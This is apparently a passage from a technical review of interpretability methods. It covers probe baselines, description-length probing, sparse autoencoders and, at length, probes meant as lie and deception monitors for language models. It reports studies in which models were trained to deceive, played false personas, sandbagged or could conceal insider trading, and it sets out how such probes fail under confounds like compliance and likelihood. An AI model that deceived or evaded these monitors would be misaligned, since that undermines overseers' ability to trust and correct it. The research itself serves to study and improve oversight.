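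Probes on the untrained LSTM beat the lookup table, which uses only the current word, because the LSTM's state also mixes in the neighbouring words. Those neighbours help to determine a word's grammatical role. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising combinations of words. To check, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word, out of about 1,000 candidates, from the state at a given position. Probes on the untrained networks did better at this than probes on any trained network. With plenty of labels, a probe can memorise which grammatical label goes with each combination of words, but with 1 per cent of the labels it has seen too few combinations to do so.

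*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. Train the same kind of probe on $B$ randomised copies of the network, and let $T_b$ be the score on copy $b$ and $T$ the score on the trained network. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1},$$

so 100 copies can give a value as low as 0.0099, and 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. The paper applies the test to BERT and the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, yet none differed significantly from probes on the 100 randomised copies. The probes used the average of each sentence's activations. Averaging fixed random word vectors gives a scrambled version of the sentence's word counts, and word counts alone say a good deal about whether a review is favourable.

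In another experiment, probes on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the randomised copies kept the trained starting vectors of the tokens, and only the layers above were random. Probes on the starting vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, and probes on the last random layer still explained 38 per cent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the gap was clear by the end of the network, but much of the geographic information was already in the starting vectors.

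In these two experiments, randomising everything measures what training contributed, while randomising everything except the starting vectors measures what the later layers contributed. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random. That is a sensible baseline for claims about individual neurons, but a linear probe would do just as well after the rotation, by the same algebra as above.

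A trained network can contain information even when a probe does no better on it than on an untrained network. In the paper's remaining experiment, on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers significantly outperformed the randomised copies, but the other layers also contain the information, much of which comes straight from the token vectors. Similarly, in Hewitt and Liang's data, a linear probe scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained network. Selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network, so the two probes probably reached similar scores in different ways.

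Beating an untrained-network baseline can also mislead. An untrained network contains no information about which country Baghdad is in, so a probe on its activations should do no better than guessing on cities it wasn't trained on. A probe on a trained network will easily do better. But training teaches a network both that Baghdad is in Iraq and that the words "Baghdad" and "Iraq" often appear together. The comparison therefore shows that the probe found something learned, but not whether it was truth or association.

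The same baseline has raised doubts about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which many researchers use to find directions without labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, called latents, using only a few at a time. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers usually show a language model some texts that activate the latent, ask for an explanation, and test how well the explanation identifies other tokens that activate it.

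Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. They scored the explanations of 100 latents from each SAE by AUROC. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped. As a check, they gave a trained network a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector. The scores then fell almost to chance, which suggests that consistent word vectors account for much of the result.

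Heap and colleagues did find that latents responded to different things in randomised and trained networks. In the randomised networks, latents tended to be active on one token or a handful, which made them easy to explain and so gave them good scores. In the trained networks, latents were active on more kinds of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. The gap in explanation scores was also wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on chess-playing transformers had found SAEs far more useful on trained networks than on random ones. Heap and colleagues therefore blame the metrics and don't claim that SAEs miss what training adds. Interventions have the same problem, since a sufficiently flexible search can make even an untrained network pass an interchange test.

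### The cost of a good fit

Zhang and Bowman's untrained network did worse than trained ones when labels were scarce, and Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe became more selective when they made it smaller. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain both results by the effort needed to reach a given accuracy, which they measure in bits.

Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as short a message as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits: almost nothing if the probe is confident and right, one bit if it gives the label even odds. At the start, however, Bob has no trained probe. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, the two train one as they go. Alice sends a first block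 of labels without any help. Both train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid h_i)} ,$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $B_2$ to $B_m$ are the later blocks. The probability $q_{j-1}(y_i \mid h_i)$ is the one that a probe trained on the first $j-1$ blocks gives to the correct label $y_i$ when it sees the activation $h_i$.

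Suppose two probes are each trained on 800 true-or-false labels, split into four blocks. After training on all 800, both give the correct label a probability of 0.98, although one had a clear pattern to learn and the other had to memorise the labels.

| Block | Clear pattern: probability | Cost in bits | Memorising: probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | no probe yet | 100 | no probe yet | 100 |
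| Next 100 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Next 200 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.60 | 147 |
| Last 400 | 0.98 | 12 | 0.80 | 129 |
| Total | | 142 | | 476 |

Without a probe, the message would take 800 bits. The two probes have equal final accuracy, but the code for the second is more than three times as long.

On ELMo's initial, context-free word vectors, Voita and Titov's MLP probe scored 93.7 per cent on parts of speech and 96.3 per cent on Hewitt and Liang's arbitrary labels, so selectivity was negative. But the description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels, was 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the arbitrary ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the arbitrary labels in eight of them, but the description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Description length also separates trained from untrained networks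 more sharply than accuracy does. On the first layer above the word vectors, the probe's accuracy was 97.8 per cent for the trained network and 95.7 per cent for the untrained one, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly and they count toward the code length. Its results mostly agreed with the online code's. One exception was coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) on ELMo's second layer. There the variational code was slightly shorter for the untrained network, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8 for the trained one, while the online code was clearly shorter for the trained network. There is some reason to trust the online code more here, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier evidence that variational codes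 often overestimate the true length by a lot.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that any such code length depends on an assumption about which probes are simple. To encode the weights, Alice and Bob must agree beforehand which values get short codes, and a researcher could choose those values to favour a particular probe. The online code avoids assigning code lengths to weights explicitly, but Alice and Bob must still agree on the probe's design and training procedure. A correlate of the property that is easy to decode also gets a short code.

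*Pareto Probing* measures accuracy and complexity separately instead of adding them together. For a linear probe, it can measure complexity by the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of dimensions of the activation that the probe uses. For any probe, it can also measure how well the probe fits its own training data after the labels are randomly shuffled. The paper plots accuracy against complexity and keeps the probes that no other probe beats on both. These probes form the Pareto frontier, and comparing the frontiers of different representations shows which one gives higher accuracy at each level of complexity.

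The argument for judging probes on both accuracy and simplicity is that either alone gives silly answers. A researcher who cares only about accuracy will build the best possible tagger, which reveals little about the network. One who cares only about simplicity should prefer one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position assigned to the word and 0 everywhere else. For tagging parts of speech, very simple probes did better on these than on BERT's activations, because a word's identity is the most useful clue and one-hot vectors present it in the plainest form. The paper concludes that tagging is too easy a task. When probes had to work out the full grammatical structure of a sentence, they did far better with BERT than with representations that ignore context.

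### Simpler predictors

The third kind of baseline keeps the labels and the examples but leaves out the network. A probe trained on one-hot vectors is an example, because those vectors contain nothing that a network computed and the probe is therefore a classifier on the text. If word counts or a lookup table predict the labels as well as a probe on the network does, that probe's score is no evidence that the network worked out anything. Zhang and Bowman's lookup table gives the correct part of speech for nine words in ten.

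Marks and Tegmark built the city statements so that neither the city nor the country predicts the label by itself. A classifier that scores each word separately and adds up the scores therefore can't tell true statements from false ones. If a probe gets nearly everything right, the network must have related the city to the country in some way. To test whether association alone is enough, one could count how often the two names occur together in a large collection of text and classify the statements by that count. High accuracy would show that the dataset can't separate truth from association, but not which of them the network represents.

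The comparison is informative only if the text classifier is simple. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the sentence determines the label at least as well as the activations do, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier would match any probe. A large language model that reads the statement and answers correctly has computed the concept itself, so its success doesn't reveal a shortcut in the data.

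The difference of means is another simple predictor. It uses the network but needs only two averages and no search, so if a more elaborate method can't beat it, there is no evidence that the method found anything more. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a large scale in *AxBench*, using Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google. From lists of concepts that other researchers had used to describe SAE latents, they sampled 500 for each of two layers in a 2-billion-parameter model and two layers in a 9-billion-parameter model. For each concept, they trained the supervised methods on 144 texts, half with the concept and half without, and then used held-out texts to test whether each method could detect it.

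Methods that learn a direction from labels, such as the difference of means, detected concepts best. SAEs were not competitive, although every concept came from a description of one of their latents. This may be due as much to the descriptions as to the latents, since a language model wrote the descriptions and could have got them wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts that contained the concept, while Gemma itself wrote those that didn't. A supervised method could therefore have learned to tell the two models' writing apart. Wu and colleagues' test set partly guards against this by including texts in which GPT-4o-mini used a word with two meanings in the sense unrelated to the concept. A direction that detected GPT-4o-mini's writing, or just the word, would wrongly flag these texts too.

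*AxBench* also tests steering, which means changing the activations so that the model brings up a concept while following an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it brought up the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every other method, and finetuning (further training of the model's weights) came second. Among the methods that change activations, the only one that came close was a new method that trains a direction for detection and steering together. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes SAEs' low ranking and argues that they can outperform simple baselines.

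Prompting is the practical baseline for any claim that a direction gives useful control, but it is less informative about representation. When a prompt makes Gemma write about the Golden Gate Bridge, we learn that the model can produce the concept, but not where or how its activations represent it.

Researchers can also train a supervised probe on SAE latents instead of raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 100 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) report in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that those probes kept improving as they used more latents, with the gains tapering off at around 512. If each concept had its own latent, one or a few should have been enough. A probe that weighs 512 latents is a supervised search in hundreds of dimensions, so it needs the same baselines as any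 other probe.

Before testing probes that detect spam, Tyagi and Heimersheim prompted the network to say whether each email was spam. They kept only the emails on which its answer agreed with the label, so that the network's mistakes wouldn't count against the probe. But in the remaining emails, the label always matches the network's answer. The discarded emails, where the two differ, could have shown whether a probe had learned to detect spam or to predict the network's answer.

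## Tests on data where the concept and its correlates come apart

In a shifted test, researchers fit the probe as usual, then try it on data in which the concept and a suspected correlate no longer go together. The emails that Tyagi and Heimersheim set aside are this kind of data. Much of the work with shifted tests concerns probes for truth, lies and deception, which researchers hope to use as monitors.

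In one of the first such tests, Levinstein and Herrmann (*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, 2023) applied earlier probes for true and false statements to negations of the statements the probes had been fitted to. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probes misclassified the negations.

Testing a probe on a new topic doesn't separate a concept from its correlates if the correlates carry over to that topic. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained probes on a small Qwen model's lies about geography, science or history and tested each probe on the other two subjects. All six AUROCs were 1.000. But the lies in all three subjects shared a template, and Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

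### What a score below chance means

If a truth probe works on honest answers but scores far below 0.5 on deceptive ones, the network has not necessarily hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates this with a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation) states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the user the true bit if the user is an ally and the opposite bit if the user is a rival. It answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to bits changes on every trial.

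With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe fitted only on ally trials therefore gets identical labels whether the researcher means it to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so for any fixed score

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} .$$

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it deceived the rival every time. At the last layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A second probe, fitted on both kinds of trial with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same rival activations. This matches the two-coordinate model of the city statements, where the original probe failed on reversed data although the network represented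 truth.

The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't measure how much separating the labels helped. And because the prompt states the bit, the probe may have read a retained copy of the input. In a variant where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models Jayabahu tested deceived reliably in that variant.

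Another of Jayabahu's experiments shows that refitting a probe for each prompt can make it generalize worse. Llama-3.1-8B played a simpler version of the game, without the letter code, under 14 system prompts. Probes refitted on ally trials for each prompt had AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe fitted on a reference prompt stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, the refitted and fixed probes both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively. The held-out ally trials could not distinguish these two directions in the same network, even though they ranked the rival trials almost oppositely.

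### Lie detectors and false personas

Published lie detectors are similarly ambiguous, because researchers often train them by telling a model to be honest or dishonest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough test so far, examines whether probes still detect falsehoods when a model plays someone who believes them.

They gave three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) 15 personas that deny established facts. Five are real-world types, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer; five are fictional, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*; and five are historical, such as a phrenologist. The system prompts name the persona but don't say how to answer. For example, a model playing a conspiracy theorist is asked "Was the 1969 Moon landing staged on a film set?" and replies that it was, while the same model as a helpful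 assistant replies that the landing was real. An automatic judge and a human check removed unclear cases, leaving 1,486 questions. Two answers to each question from each of the three models gave 8,916 responses.

In this dataset, a lie is an answer that contradicts the model's default belief, which is the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues chose this definition for safety reasons, because a user who reads a falsehood is misinformed whether or not the persona "believes" it.

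In the original dataset, every true answer follows the assistant's system prompt and every false one follows a persona's, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore put both answers after the same persona prompt, so that the prompt no longer indicates whether the answer is true. The conspiracy theorist, for example, gives the false answer in one transcript and the assistant's true answer, inserted by the researchers, in the other.

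This shared prompt also reverses two other correlates. After a persona prompt, the true answer is out of character and improbable. To examine such correlates separately, von Klinski and colleagues built three more datasets:

- In the likelihood set, the model sees 16 rounds of a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, most of them answered wrongly. By the next question, the wrong answer is always the more probable one.
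- In the persona-belief set, the system prompt describes someone with a private false belief, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 times 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
- In the compliance set, the model must put its answer in a particular kind of bracket. The correct answer uses the wrong brackets and the incorrect answer the right ones. Some prompts require square brackets and others round ones, so the shape alone doesn't reveal the label.

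They tested eight linear probes from earlier work, plus a version of one that they adapted to chat. The probes differ mainly in their training data. One uses plain true and false statements, including Marks and Tegmark's cities dataset. Two use instruction pairs, in which the model states the same fact after being told to be honest and after being told to be dishonest. DolusChat, another training set, has 129,776 responses and pairs a truthful answer with a dishonest answer to the same prompt. The follow-up probe, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), asks the model whether it has just lied and uses the activation where it answers yes or no. Two minimal probes each use a single question and subtract the activation for one answer from the activation for the other.

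These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with correct answers as the positive examples.

| Training data of the probe | Own prompt | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, adapted to chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instruction pairs, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
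| Instruction pairs, principal component | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question about lying | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| One question: "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| One question: "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
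| Statements in chat plus forced opposites (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When each answer appears under its own prompt, six of the earlier probes score fairly well. When the answers share a prompt, the follow-up probe's score falls from 0.901 to 0.328 and one instruction-pair probe's falls from 0.862 to 0.438. The DolusChat probe's score barely changes, which makes sense because the prompt never predicted the label in its training data either.

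Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether the drop came simply from inserting answers that the model would not have given. They put both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, so that this time the false answer was the inserted one. The follow-up probe then scored 0.991, and the instruction-pair probe recovered to 0.819. The drop therefore depends mainly on whether the prompt makes the true answer or the false one the natural reply, rather than on the use of inserted text.

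The compliance results are the most lopsided in the table. Every earlier probe scores below 0.4 except the last, which ranks answers the wrong way round even under their own prompts. Scores near zero mean that the probes consistently track something that is reversed in this set. That may be likelihood rather than compliance itself, because a correctly formatted answer is also more probable. But the chat-adapted statement probe and the follow-up probe both score 1.000 on the likelihood set, so likelihood can't fully explain their compliance scores.

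It is less clear that compliance explains the failures under the shared persona prompt. Nearly all the earlier probes fail the compliance set on Llama, yet their scores under the shared prompt range from 0.325 to 0.901. DolusChat has the lowest compliance score of all and the highest shared-prompt score of any earlier probe. Its result also suggests that a large dataset doesn't help with a correlate it never reverses.

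### Training on forced opposites

The new probe in the table follows from this diagnosis. Von Klinski and colleagues started with the chat version of the statement probe, which uses true and false statements about cities and Spanish translations, both plain and negated. They added chemical symbols as a third topic, then turned statements into yes-or-no questions and added a system prompt that demands the wrong answer. For example, "No matter the question, always answer with No" comes before a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. They inserted both answers and labelled "Yes" as true. The model assigned more than 99 per cent of the probability to the wrong answer that the prompt demanded.

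These examples make compliance and likelihood useless as shortcuts. If the probe gives weight to compliance, it scores the forced-opposite examples the wrong way round, and each such mistake increases the logistic regression loss. Only factual correctness matches the labels in both the ordinary statements and the forced opposites, so a direction that follows correctness fits both best. With this addition, the AUROC under the shared persona prompt rose from 0.885 to 0.976. Leaving out the chemical symbols made almost no difference, so the forced opposites account for the gain over the chat version.

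Most of the improvement over the original statement probe, which scored 0.607, came from measuring the activation at the token that ends the model's turn instead of at the last token of the statement. That change alone raised the score to 0.898, while the compliance score stayed at 0.164. So a probe can do fairly well on personas and still be badly confounded with obedience.

The perfect scores on the three confounder sets are much weaker evidence than they look. Von Klinski and colleagues say these scores were to be expected, because they designed the training data to break the link between truth and the properties that the sets test. The persona results are more informative because the training data contained no personas, although the shared prompt also reverses likelihood and compliance. On the persona tests, the new probe averaged at least 0.900 on each of the three models. It did worst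 on fictional characters, scoring only 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books under the shared prompt.

The Gemma 4 results show that a probe can do well on tests of known confounders and still fail another test. The follow-up probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 when each persona answer was under its own prompt, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

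One plausible but untested explanation is that the model answers the follow-up question in character. A conspiracy theorist who has just said that the Moon landing was real would naturally answer "yes, I lied." The probe would then be tracking whether the speaker contradicts the persona's beliefs. That is a failure by von Klinski and colleagues' definition, though someone who defines a lie by the character's beliefs could call it a success.

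Besides running the test with negations, Levinstein and Herrmann argue on conceptual grounds that such methods are unlikely to find a model's beliefs even if it has them. One reason is the problem of correlates, which is that a finite set of labels fits other properties besides truth. A confounder set rules out one or two of these properties at a time, but the researcher has to think of them first, and nobody had thought of whatever reversed the follow-up probe on Gemma 4.

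### Does poor transfer show that there is no common direction?

A failed shifted test discredits the direction that failed. Some researchers have gone further and concluded that language models have several separate notions of truth, because probes trained on one kind of statement often fail on another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reject this inference in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They propose that a network contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work for all kinds of statement to those that work for only one.

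Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also made two datasets of unusual lies. For the sycophantic one, Llama 3.3 70B answered science questions, then answered them again for a user who claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. An answer counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original choice for the user's. In the honest examples, the user preferred the model's original choice. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so agreement doesn't distinguish lies from honest answers. For the second dataset, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then breaks the user's expectation, and they count it as the lie.

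Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four, but scored only around 0.55 on the two datasets of lies. The probe trained on the inverted expectations scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, partly because its training labels mark true statements as lies. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, about as well as the best specialised probe for each. So there is a direction that works across all these datasets, although training on narrower data didn't find it.

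That refutes the step from poor transfer to absence. But it doesn't show that the network has one general notion of truth, as a small example makes clear. Suppose that for factual statements truth shifts only the first of two coordinates, and for sycophantic answers only the second:

$$h_{\text{fact}} = (3c + \varepsilon_1,\; \varepsilon_2), \qquad h_{\text{syc}} = (\varepsilon_1,\; 3c + \varepsilon_2),$$

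with $c = \pm 1$ for true and false and independent noise of variance one. A probe trained on facts finds $(1,0)$. It is 99.9 per cent accurate on facts and 50 per cent accurate on sycophancy. A probe trained on both finds $(1,1)$, whose score is $3c + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ in either case, so its accuracy is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2})$, or 98.3 per cent, on both. The joint direction works everywhere although the two kinds have nothing in common. It is just the sum of two specialised directions.

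Ying and colleagues raise this possibility, and some of their experiments bear on it. In one, they trained a joint probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions all worked across the datasets. After they removed the shared directions, each kind of statement still had its own directions, which were accurate on that kind and near chance on the others.

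In another experiment, Ying and colleagues erased everything that a linear probe could use to tell true from false in one kind of statement. New probes trained on each remaining kind were still perfect on their own data, but they now transferred only to some of the other kinds, and which ones depended on what had been erased. The researchers then fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results and found the largest share of capacity in directions common to three to six kinds. If that is right, the network represents truth in a way that falls between one universal direction and a sum of unrelated ones. But the fitting method favours explanations with few subspaces, so the exact division of capacity shouldn't be relied on much.

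Another common argument for separate truths is geometric: probes trained on different kinds of statement often point in nearly perpendicular directions. Ying and colleagues show that this means little. Their probes for definitional and empirical truth have an ordinary cosine similarity near zero, yet the first transfers to the second with an AUROC of 0.99. Activations vary along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions in any important way, and two probes can differ freely along the rest without changing their scores. A better comparison weights the dimensions by how much the test data vary along them:

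$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}} ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer between datasets, against 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is less mysterious than it seems, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe $B$ is nearly perfect on its own kind of statement, then probe $A$ succeeds there to the extent that its scores agree with $B$'s. Calculating it requires a probe already trained on the target data, so it can't warn anyone about a kind of lie that they haven't collected.

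Training a model as an assistant can also change how well truth probes work on a different kind of lie. Probes for factual, logical, fictional and definitional truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the version trained as an assistant.

A direction that detects lies everywhere is not necessarily one that the network uses. Ying and colleagues added their directions to Llama 8B's activations while the model processed correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Most specialised directions shifted the balance towards the correct answer, but the general one shifted it towards the incorrect one. The effects were small, and a factual test favours directions that come from factual data.

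### Other ways to find a direction that transfers

If a better direction exists, researchers still have to find it without labelled examples of every possible lie. Natarajan and colleagues matched probes to kinds of deception instead of relying on a single detector. They began with the instruction-pair method on Gemma 2 9B, testing 2,000 combinations of prompt pair, factual dataset, layer and token position. The choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC, and the factual dataset for only 2.5 per cent. They then wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery.

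Across ten test datasets, the standard prompts averaged 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset gave 0.797, but that choice used the test data, so the score includes some luck. Two checks suggest that it isn't all luck. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset also scored best on the other half in 45 per cent of trials, against 6 per cent by chance. On artificial datasets made for each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the top three for half of the kinds, though knowing the kind in advance helped less for the rest.

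Natarajan and colleagues think that these probes detect the intention to deceive. But in their training data, the model's response is the same fact under both prompts, so the label depends only on which instruction preceded it. Jayabahu found that similar probes could still tell the two instructions apart when the response stated no answer and so couldn't be a lie. One of Natarajan and colleagues' examples looks much like the compliance problem. The prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and the standard probe flags the truthful reply as deceptive.

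Natarajan and colleagues' modest gain from a single probe need not contradict Ying and colleagues' result, because the two groups used different methods to find a direction. Natarajan and colleagues looked for the best direction that a pair of instructions could produce, while Ying and colleagues trained directly on every kind of lie. Even in Natarajan and colleagues' data, probes trained on the target dataset itself scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the information was present in linear form but the instruction pairs did not lead to it.

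Yoo and Skapars (2026) make this point especially clearly in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play deception and tested them on other settings, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and a report in which the model could conceal insider trading. Using all the activations, the probe scored 0.606 on sandbagging and 0.706 on the insider-trading report. They then found the 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which those activations vary most, and let the probe use only some of them. They still fitted its weights to role-play labels alone. With around 14 well-chosen components, the probe scored 0.832 on sandbagging and 0.929 on the report.

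However, they used labels from the new setting to choose the components, so the result shows that a transferable direction was available in the role-play data, but not how to recognise it in advance. Picking the components with the most variance didn't work in these two settings, nor did picking those with the largest weights in the original probe. They had partial success when a language model described each component from its most extreme examples and judged whether the contrast would generalise. Components chosen this way closed 78 per cent of the gap on insider trading and 25 per cent on sandbagging. These results come from one model and one training dataset.

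A third approach restricts the search before using any labelled lies. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had small Llama models play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three main directions along which these averages varied. Probes limited to these three directions transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes on the full activations, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

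Persona directions have correlates too. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, rebuilt the difference between the deceptive and honest characters for Llama 3.3 70B and added ten new roles, some of which falsely claim ignorance. The resulting direction, which was not trained on labelled lies, averaged 0.916 across six datasets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes tested outside their training data. But a direction built from sycophantic and critical characters, none of them deceptive, did slightly better when the hardest dataset was left out. What these directions have in common may therefore not be deception.

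In that hardest dataset, the model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question although it does. To remove the influence of wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The persona direction scored 0.721. They also scored the same replies with 1,000 random directions, and the middle 95 per cent of those scores reached up to 0.733, so a direction chosen at random could do as well on these replies.

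They also built a direction for knowledge itself by comparing questions that the model can answer with questions that nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. It scored 0.793 on the identical replies, above the random range. It also succeeded on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. One correlate remains, because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions.

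The simplest remedy is to collect more varied examples, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a dataset built for this purpose, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Variety helps only if the new examples separate the concept from its correlates. When Al Zami and colleagues expanded the questions for their characters from 30 to 150, the average across datasets fell to 0.881, below the 0.911 of the best single family of questions. Von Klinski and colleagues needed only a few simple topics because they had deliberately reversed the correlate.

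## Removing or adding the direction

A probe that passes every test on shifted data only reads the activations, so it can't show whether later layers depend on what it finds. Researchers test that by changing the activations and checking how the output changes.

### Information that a network doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data where verb tense couldn't help with the task, then probed them for tense. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. From MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so the tense is the same whichever answer is correct. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

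They then trained probes to recognise the tense of other sentences, using different verbs for training and testing. Guessing would score 50 per cent. In one LSTM network, the probe scored 82.8 per cent when the network had been trained only on the past tense and 82.9 per cent when it had been trained on ordinary data. Probes for whether the subject was singular or plural gave similar results, at 78.8 and 79.5 per cent.

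Most of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which an earlier system had learned. When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting vectors instead, the tense probes scored only 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still nearly equal and still above chance. In an artificial version of the task, a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and half of the strings contained a "c" at a random later position. Probes identified the strings containing the "c" with accuracy far above chance, especially in networks with larger hidden vectors. A network with spare capacity may keep information that its task does not require.

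### How to delete a direction

The simplest way to remove a direction $v$ of length one is to subtract each activation's projection onto it:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v .$$

After this, every activation has a projection of zero along $v$. But deleting a probe's direction doesn't always delete the concept. In the earlier example of six statements with two coordinates, truth shifts the first coordinate, a city's fame shifts both, and logistic regression finds the direction $(1,-1)$. Deleting that direction replaces both coordinates with their average, which is $-2$, $1$ or $4$ for true statements and $-4$, $-1$ or $2$ for false ones. The old classifier can no longer tell true statements from false ones, but a new one with its threshold at zero still gets four of the six right.

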